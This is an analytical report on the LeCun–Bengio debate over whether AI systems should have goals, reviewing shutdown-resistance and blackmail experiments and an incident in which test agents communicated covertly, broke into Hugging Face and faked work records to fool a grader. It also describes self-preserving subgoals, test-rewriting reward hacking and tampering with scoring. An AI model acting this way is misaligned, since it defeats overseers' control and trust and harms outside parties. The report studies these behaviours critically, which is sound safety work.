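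LeCun objected in a Facebook post. This report quotes the posts from copies other people made, and *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* has the fullest copy of LeCun's. He rejected "the whole premise" because he didn't think any system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". He therefore gave the opposite advice to Bengio's, that designers should build AI systems that can "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails.

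Bengio replied that he opposed implicit and uncontrolled goals, and that people could build an agent on top of a non-agentic predictor. Balázs Kégl, a machine-learning researcher, then said that the real question was whether goals are explicit or implicit, and Bengio agreed.

Bengio's reply was consistent with *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), where he had said that the path to safe agents starts with AI that isn't agentic. He said it again on 5 February 2026 at a workshop at Mila, where LeCun gave the next talk. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), someone asked Bengio whether removing agency would make a system less capable. He answered that people could add agency on top of the predictor and keep it under their control. LeCun's post left this out, though that was easy to do because Bengio tends to stress the goal-free part.

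### Three meanings of "goal"

The two men used "goal" and "objective" for different things. A weather model helps to separate them.

- A *training objective* is the quantity that engineers raise or lower while they adjust a network. For the weather model, it is the gap between its forecasts and the weather that followed.
- A *task* is what somebody asks the finished system to do, such as forecasting Thursday's rain in Lyon.
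- A *preference about outcomes* is a tendency to choose outputs because of what they will bring about. The weather model has none. It gives the same forecast whether or not the farmers need rain.

A system whose forecasts affect events could prefer some outcomes to others without losing any accuracy. Suppose a town asks a system how likely its petrol stations are to run dry this weekend. If the system publishes 90%, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the stations run dry nine times out of ten. If it publishes 10%, few drivers bother, and the stations run dry one time in ten. Both forecasts are accurate, so a training objective that rewards only accuracy doesn't favour either. A system that preferred empty petrol stations could publish 90% every time without lowering its score. At the Mila workshop, Bengio said that a predictor's choice among such forecasts shouldn't depend on their effects.

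Bengio and colleagues later defined this idea formally. They call a predictor *consequence-invariant* if its answers stay the same when their consequences are shuffled and everything else is held fixed. They proved that the best estimate the data supports has this property. A machine that gives the same answer to every question has it too, so having no preferences isn't enough to make a machine useful. The Predictor also needs a training objective that rewards accuracy.

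### Where do they contradict each other?

LeCun claims that every useful system has an objective. This is true of training objectives, since an untrained network produces noise. But a system can be useful without preferring some outcomes to others, as a weather forecasting model is. LeCun mostly wants to build machines that act, though, and he is right about those, because a robot choosing between two corridors has to rank them by where they lead.

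LeCun has used the word "objective" this way for years. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), his slides for a conference, described the objective as a measure of an agent's "happiness" that drives it to do what people want. In Delhi, Bengio proposed doing without that kind of objective, but he never suggested training a network without any objective.

| Meaning of "goal" | LeCun's planner | Bengio's predictor | LLM agents in use |
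|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict future states and costs | Estimate probabilities accurately | Predict text, then earn rewards |
| Task | Reach the goal people set | Answer a question | Follow the instructions |
| Preference about outcomes | The assigned goal and guardrails only | None | Whatever training produced |

The real contradiction is in the last row. LeCun wants the assigned goal to be the system's only preference, while Bengio wants the part that understands the world to have no preferences. Even here they are closer than LeCun's post suggests, because the world model in LeCun's design only makes predictions, and the preferences are in the planner around it.

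A critic of Bengio's plan doubts that understanding can be fully separated from action. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that nobody can work out what causes what from data without either making assumptions about causes or taking actions. Suppose hospital records show that 30% of the patients who took a drug died, compared with 10% of those who didn't. The drug may be deadly, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients. Researchers could settle the question by running a trial, but not by collecting more records of the same kind.

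Bengio once held a similar view. *The agent perspective* (Plus, August 2020) reported that he thought true AI would be possible only when machines could interact with the world and adapt to the consequences of their actions. In a November 2025 talk, he answered that Scientist AI resembles a theoretical scientist, not an experimental one, and that people could later use it to plan experiments (Bengio, 2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*). That partly meets the objection, because a theorist can read about trials that other people ran. But when nobody has run the right trial, somebody has to choose one and carry it out. Leaving that to people would be safer but slower, and companies in a hurry would be tempted to let the machine do it.

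### Do LLMs really have no objectives?

LeCun had been making part of this argument since at least July 2023, when his slides (LeCun, 2023) listed "behaving properly" among the things LLMs were bad at, because they mimic behaviour from their training data. In 2026 ThePrint quoted him as saying that LLMs can only "predict one word after another". Predicting the next word is a training objective, so his claim makes sense only if he means that LLMs have no preferences about outcomes.

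That is a fair description of a model trained only to predict text. If it continues a ransom note, it writes threats because ransom notes contain them, not because it wants the money. But this is only limited reassurance, because imitation can produce the same behavior as a goal. A program that imitated a chess champion well enough would win games, whether or not it wanted to. Similarly, a model that imitates someone who lies to keep a job may tell the same lies. Bengio counts such imitation as one source of implicit goals.

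After training a model to predict text, companies also train it to produce answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to flatter. Then they give it tasks whose results a program can check, let it make many attempts and strengthen whatever led to success, so this training objective depends on outcomes.

A simplified example shows how such training can produce a goal nobody chose. Engineers ask a model to repair faulty programs and count a repair as successful if the program passes its tests. In 98% of attempts the model tries to fix the fault, which works 40% of the time. In the other 2% it rewrites the tests, which works 95% of the time. The engineers keep the successful attempts, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. If the success rates stay the same, the model rewrites the tests in about 5% of attempts after one round and 61% after five.

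As Turner argued about reward in general, this doesn't prove that the model cares about passing tests. It may just have a habit. Locking the test files is one way to find out, because a model with only the habit would fail, while one that looked for another way to pass would be acting on something much more like a preference about outcomes. Bengio used the same idea in his November 2025 talk, where he defined a system as agentic to the extent that it reaches its goals in spite of bad luck and opposition.

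He illustrated this with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, the chance of winning by random play is around 1 in 10²⁰⁰. He used the calculation to argue that a predictor is very unlikely to become agentic by accident. The calculation also counts against LeCun. An LLM agent that completes a programming job of several hundred steps, and recovers from its mistakes on the way, succeeds because training has made it good at reaching outcomes, not by chance.

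In a conversation in Delhi on 19 February, LeCun described LLMs as mostly information retrieval but made an exception for code and perhaps some mathematics, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). Programs can check results most easily in those subjects, so companies can most easily train models on outcomes there.

LeCun's claim therefore fits the LLMs of 2020 better than those of 2026. He could defend a narrower claim, that an LLM has no list of objectives its designers can read and that nothing in its design forces it to check each action against one before acting. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust LLMs, but it means only that their goals are hidden, which is Bengio's complaint.

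### What does "by construction" guarantee?

LeCun's case for his design is strongest on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. At the Mila workshop he argued that some prompt can always get around an LLM's safety training, whereas his planner would check its guardrails each time it chose an action. A user who typed "forget your rules" would change the planner's task but not its guardrails. The separate checker Bengio wants would also have this advantage.

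The guarantee is much weaker against subgoals. Suppose a planner has to keep a hospital's booking system online for a month. Its guardrails forbid it to hurt anyone, delete records or overspend. There is a 5% chance that the staff will switch the planner off, in which case the booking system fails. If the planner just does its job, it has a 95% chance of success. If it first copies itself to a spare server, where the staff probably won't look, the chance rises to 99%. Neither plan breaks a guardrail, so the planner makes the copy.

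LeCun promised a planner that would fulfil the goal it was given, obey every constraint and do nothing else. Such a planner will still adopt subgoals, because they are ways of fulfilling its goal, and a better planner will find more of them.

Safety then depends on how designers specify the guardrails. A rule against copying would still allow similar plans, as the penalties did with the coffee robot, and LeCun's post didn't explain how designers could define submission to humans well enough to rule them all out.

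LeCun's two "musts" can also conflict. If the booking system can stay online only by deleting old records, and the guardrails forbid that, no plan satisfies both the goal and the guardrails. The guardrails should take priority, and LeCun would presumably agree, since he calls them constraints. But then the machine won't always fulfil its goal, and designers have to decide what it does instead. Stopping is a sensible default for a coffee robot but not for a machine halfway through surgery.

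### An agent made from a predictor

Bengio explained his alternative in more detail in April 2026, when he told Wiblin how to turn an honest predictor into an agent. The predictor estimates how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent acts on those estimates.

Suppose a customer wants an AI agent to get a refund for a cancelled flight. An honest claim has a 60% chance of getting the refund without violating the agent's safety goal. A forged doctor's note would probably get the money, but it would almost certainly violate the safety goal, so its chance of achieving both is 2%. The agent sends the honest claim because it is more likely to achieve both.

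Bengio's design is very close to LeCun's planner. Each combines a predictive model with a goal and a safety condition, both specified by people. The main difference is that Bengio wants strong evidence that the predictor is honest before anyone builds an agent from it.

Because of this likeness, Bengio's worry about subgoals applies to his own agent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the customer changes her mind and withdraws the claim. The chance of a refund then falls from 60% to 54%. If the agent can file the claim in a form that she can't withdraw, the chance goes back up to 60%, so the agent will choose that form unless the safety goal rules it out. An honest predictor helps, because anyone who asks it whether the customer could still withdraw will get a truthful answer. But someone has to think to ask, or write the safety goal to cover this case.

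Bengio knew this was unfinished. In November 2025 he raised the question of how to keep an agent from having bad instrumental goals, but left it "for future talks". By April he believed the mathematics behind the Predictor could provide similar guarantees for an agent, but the proof he and his colleagues published that summer was about the Predictor.

### Explicit or implicit?

Kégl's formulation explains why LeCun and Bengio agree that LLMs are unsafe. An LLM picks up goals from imitating people and earning rewards, and nobody can inspect those goals because nobody writes them down. Both men want people to state a system's goals openly, so on that point LeCun's "AI systems *should* have goals" is compatible with Bengio's revised message.

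Explicit and implicit goals are hard to separate in a real system, however. In his 2017 slides, LeCun described an agent's objective as partly hardwired and partly trainable. His later design kept a learned part, the critic, and whatever it learns is implicit in Kégl's sense. Instructions in ordinary language have a similar problem. In Delhi, LeCun said that everyone would manage a staff of intelligent machines that would do their bidding and might be smarter than they are. A manager who tells an assistant to get a meeting with the minister by Friday doesn't add "without bribing anyone". The assistant's interpretation of that explicit instruction is implicit, and Bengio includes such interpretations among the goals that training instils without anyone choosing them.

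Stating a goal openly also doesn't solve the problem of instrumental convergence. The coffee robot's goal was fully explicit, and staying switched on was not part of it. Bengio agreed with Kégl's formulation, but it covers only his worry about what training puts into a machine. In the exchange, neither man addressed Bengio's other worry, about what a capable machine would do with a perfectly clear goal.

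LeCun also didn't say who "we" are in "the goals we give them". A machine that can only obey is only as safe as the person giving the orders, unless its guardrails also constrain its owner. Bengio had no technical answer to this problem either. His guarantee doesn't cover misuse, and he told Wiblin that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He had come to think that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than an AI escaping control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent the escape. To reduce the risk of such a power grab, he proposed treaties in which countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

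## What do the experiments and incidents since 2024 show about the dispute?

LeCun and Bengio argued for years about machines that nobody had built. Since late 2024, researchers have tested whether real language models protect themselves, and in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Bengio took the early tests seriously enough to change his career. When he launched LawZero, he said he was responding to evidence of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" in the leading models (Fortune, 2025).

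In the abstract of his conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio wrote that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as models get better at reasoning and planning. This would be worrying if changes in the models alone explained the increase, but researchers have also been looking harder for such behaviour and designing scenarios to provoke it. Individual experiments are therefore more informative than the number of reports.

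### Do language models resist being switched off?

The closest experiment to Russell's coffee robot comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer that the models operated by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could find and change the script that carried out the shutdown.

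In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The full study covered more models and many prompt wordings, and the highest rate of sabotage was 97%.

The best rival explanation is that the instructions were unclear. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while working in Palisade's setup. The model treated the maths as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to it. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini stopped sabotaging the shutdown, as did o3 and another OpenAI model.

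This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but much weaker evidence against Russell's argument. A model that sabotages a shutdown script to finish some math problems is behaving like his coffee robot, which had no survival instinct either. The result also partly supports LeCun, who had said that simple terms would prevent the problem, because here a clearer sentence was enough.

In Palisade's later tests, clearer wording reduced sabotage in most models but didn't always eliminate it. Models also resisted more when the prompt said that they would never run again after the shutdown. That could be sensible reasoning about the task, since a model that will run again might finish the problems later. Or the phrase might lead the model to write what a person facing death would write.

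A model that sabotages no shutdowns in a test may still do so occasionally. If it has a 1% chance of sabotaging each shutdown, 100 runs will show no sabotage 37% of the time.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In a second experiment that Bengio often mentions, a model blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it, according to UDLAP's *AI can lie, hack and blackmail*, a summary of his interview with the World Economic Forum. The summary also reports his view that models can pick up self-preservation by imitating people.

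Anthropic, which ran that test, then tried a similar one on 16 models from several companies. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put each model in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

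Lynch and colleagues then varied the story. When nobody threatened to replace the model and the company's plans didn't conflict with its goal, no model blackmailed anyone. But when the emails said that the replacement would have the same goal, models still used blackmail.

Russell's argument can't easily explain that last result. If a second robot will fetch the coffee just as well, the goal of fetching coffee gives the first no reason to resist being switched off. The models might not have treated the emails as true, but Bengio's explanation seems more natural. Machines never went through natural selection, as LeCun and Zador had pointed out, but humans did, and language models trained on human writing may have learned to imitate the human survival instinct. Neither side in the Facebook thread considered this possibility.

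The strongest objection to the experiment is that its story seemed to call for blackmail. The deadline and the affair appeared close together in a short set of emails, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this might have pushed the models towards using them. A model trained on many thrillers might simply have continued the plot.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. We'd expect the reverse if the model were only playing along with an obvious fiction, so this result also counts against that explanation. It isn't decisive, because a model playing its part thoroughly might also write that the situation was real.

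A British test in July 2026 offers better evidence, because the target was real. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately.

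### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI restarted a large test of its agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The instructions prohibited any other method. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. The investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

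Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the test, which led them to expect that a scoring program would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the program.

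OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have earned full marks on the first night by handing in what they had.

"Expected" and "motive" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. In those notes, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one agent elsewhere in the records refused, calling the activity malicious.

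Little of this looks like a fear of being switched off. Some agents ran experiments that risked wrecking their own task, or ended their own runs early, to gather information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told one agent that it had no score to lose because it had already seen the forbidden answer. That fits LeCun's 2019 point that an agent's motive to stay on lasts only as long as it has reward to gain, whereas an agent with a strong survival instinct would be expected to refuse.

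The agents did seek access, information and computing power they hadn't been given, much as Omohundro had predicted. Hundreds of agents with different practice programs arrived at the same intermediate steps. This isn't a full demonstration of instrumental convergence, though, because every agent's final goal was to pass the same test.

### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

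On 12 October, LeCun gave a similar explanation in Seoul when journalists asked him about AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms. According to a Chinese report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he blamed faulty sandboxes and a lack of security expertise at the companies deploying the agents. He admitted that the problem wasn't simple, but said engineers could solve it. A Korean report of the same event, 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), quotes him as calling an AI takeover science fiction and saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

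Bengio was far more alarmed. In September he told the news agency AFP there was a reason companies were saying "that we're losing control", and that people like him had expected this for a long time. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) attributes the phrase to Bengio, but in the full quotation he attributes it to the companies. He was most worried that agents could learn to get past any company's defences. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme outcome, and said even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

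A week later, Bengio took the argument to the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had acted dangerously "against instructions" and had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He listed loss of control as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power.

| | LeCun | Bengio | What the investigators found |
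|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents do as they were told? | Yes, exactly | No, they acted against instructions | They pursued a passing score and broke the rules on how to get one |
| What went wrong? | The sandboxes leaked | Agents pursued goals nobody had specified | The agents got out, and most of those on the board were willing to attack |
| What should people do? | Build better security, then better AI | Require proof of safety before training and release, with licences and insurance | Outside the investigation |

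Bengio, not LeCun, is right about the agents' instructions. OpenAI told the agents to use one weakness in one practice program, and nobody asked them to attack another company. LeCun's remark makes more sense if "asked" refers to what the test seemed to reward, because the agents took whatever steps seemed to lead to a passing score.

On that reading, LeCun's explanation is close to Russell's 2019 argument, which didn't depend on malice. LeCun describes agents that broke into a company without malice while trying to pass a test. He offers the lack of malice as reassurance, but it was what worried Russell, because it means well-meaning designers can cause the problem without noticing.

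Bengio's account also needs correcting. He told the Security Council that the agents had tried to evade detection, and the diplomats probably imagined agents hiding from OpenAI. The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents in their records were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their work, and that about 7% had succeeded in faking small parts of it. But in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This may not be very reassuring, since a technique for faking records also works on people.

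### Did anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun had asked in 2019 why anyone would leave out the brakes. OpenAI had an understandable reason to turn off some safeguards. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells to the public, and the rest were copies of an internal research model it didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol normally runs with classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with hacking. OpenAI had deliberately switched these off, presumably because they would have interfered with a test of the model's hacking ability. The investigators didn't study whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

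OpenAI did have other safeguards, such as the sandboxes, but they failed. LeCun's criticism may well be fair, but it weakens his earlier argument that competent people would install safeguards that work. He now says that many leading AI companies don't understand security, and that the companies deploying agents in South Korea didn't either. Even if what happened was "totally preventable," the dispute was about whether engineers would prevent it.

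He could reply that companies will learn from the embarrassment, as aircraft makers learned from crashes. That is plausible for this kind of fault. But in the Munk debate he proposed testing each machine before building a smarter one, and here the test itself harmed an outside company. Engineers can test carefully, as he advises, only if they can already contain what they are testing.

### Were the faults noticed and corrected in time?

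LeCun expected people to see bad effects and fix them. The summer's events partly support him, but they also show that a fix can fail quickly.

- **Mid-June:** OpenAI agents on a web-search task use an obscure German wiki to swap answers, leaving about 18,000 posts. Activity drops sharply a day after OpenAI finds out, according to researchers cited by Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research.
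- **26 June:** An agent gains administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that agents are also using to leave each other messages.
- **4 July:** The agents' heavy use of that system causes an outage. OpenAI starts a security investigation the next day, pauses some tests, fixes the flaw behind the administrator access and erases the messages.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarts the tests. Within about a day, agents are exchanging messages again.
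- **11 July:** Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out.

People noticed every one of these problems and acted, and nobody has reported permanent damage. In that sense, people lost control for days and then regained it. But OpenAI had known for days or weeks that its agents were inventing ways to communicate, and its fix worked for about a day. The fix resembled the coffee robot's designers penalising one trick, after which the robot found another. The investigators add that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

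Speed was part of the difficulty. Seventy thousand messages in five days is about ten a minute, and the investigators couldn't read everything themselves, even afterwards. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse the records. They warned that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

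In 2019 Bengio feared that people would get little time or warning in which to learn, but so far they have had plenty of warnings. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. The investigator and LeCun, in his interview, drew opposite conclusions from a failure that people caught. LeCun's conclusion is reasonable if the next failures are about as large and as easy to notice as this one, because people can keep learning from them. But the July agents gave themselves away partly by overloading a computer, and the investigator's concern is reasonable if later agents are more careful, since they might go unnoticed.

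### Did subgoals arise without built-in drives?

Here the evidence favours Russell and Bengio. As far as anyone has reported, no engineer at OpenAI programmed the agents with a drive to communicate secretly, gather access or study the scoring system. The agents took these steps because doing so seemed useful for passing. Bengio's description of the agents as coordinating "toward goals nobody had specified" is accurate for these intermediate goals.

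Training may have produced some of the behaviour more directly. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. OpenAI called the main model a "highly-persistent internal model". An agent trained to persist and cooperate might do both out of habit, without working out that doing so serves its goal.

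Habit alone doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because when one way of deceiving the imagined checker failed, they tried another, and they changed plans as they learned more. They didn't reach their goal, but they spent several days searching for new approaches after setbacks, which is what Bengio's definition of an agentic system would lead us to look for.

The incident also bears on Mitchell's argument at the Munk debate that a truly smart machine would know we didn't want it to do harm. In the July agents at least, understanding what people wanted did not ensure that they acted on it. These agents are far less capable than the machine she had in mind, but they recognised in their notes that the attack was out of bounds, and nearly all of the agents on the board still joined it.

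### Could LeCun's own design have done better?

LeCun can fairly say that none of this tests the objective-driven AI he proposes. He has long called LLMs unsafe, so their misbehaviour is what he predicted. In Seoul he said that any system acting in the world needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions" (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). According to 金融界, he also thinks fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to behave, can't fully restrain an LLM, whereas objective-driven AI would check its safety constraints before acting.

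The Korean report seems to contradict this, since 박 reports him as saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He may have meant that fine-tuning helps but isn't enough. 박 also reports that he thinks today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. The software exception is important because the danger under discussion is hacking.

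His design might have handled the impossible tasks better. Its planner could be given the goal of retrieving the data and a strict constraint to use only the specified weakness. No plan for an impossible task would satisfy both, so a planner that worked as intended would stop and report failure. The July agents had the same rule in their instructions, but nothing in their design forced them to obey it.

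Whether the constraint works then depends on how it is measured. If the planner counts the rule as satisfied whenever the scoring program records a pass, deceiving that program becomes a valid plan. The July agents spent days working on such a deception. Designers would have to define the constraint by what the machine actually did, and they would still need a separate rule against attacking other companies.

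Better prediction alone wouldn't have been enough. The agents predicted in detail, but wrongly, how a program would judge their records, and planned accordingly. They lacked a reason to reject plans they recognised as wrong. LeCun's guardrails are supposed to supply one, but he has yet to publish a test in which a capable planner is under pressure to get around them. Until he does, LLM failures aren't evidence for or against his design.

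### What about far more capable machines?

OpenAI limited the July investigation to the agents' behaviour over about two and a half weeks. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

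It also can't show how often agents behave this way. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. Of the agents that had settled on the board before the attack, over 90% joined in. An estimate of the danger from the next agent could fall almost anywhere between those figures, depending on what that agent comes across.

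None of these systems could have kept people from switching them off for long, so the cases don't settle the central question of the 2019 thread. A much more capable machine might understand instructions better and follow them more reliably, as the results with clearer shutdown instructions suggest. It could also pursue the same goals more effectively, without causing an outage. The replayed British test hints that it will be hard to tell which is happening, because newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but their output also more often identified the situation as a test.
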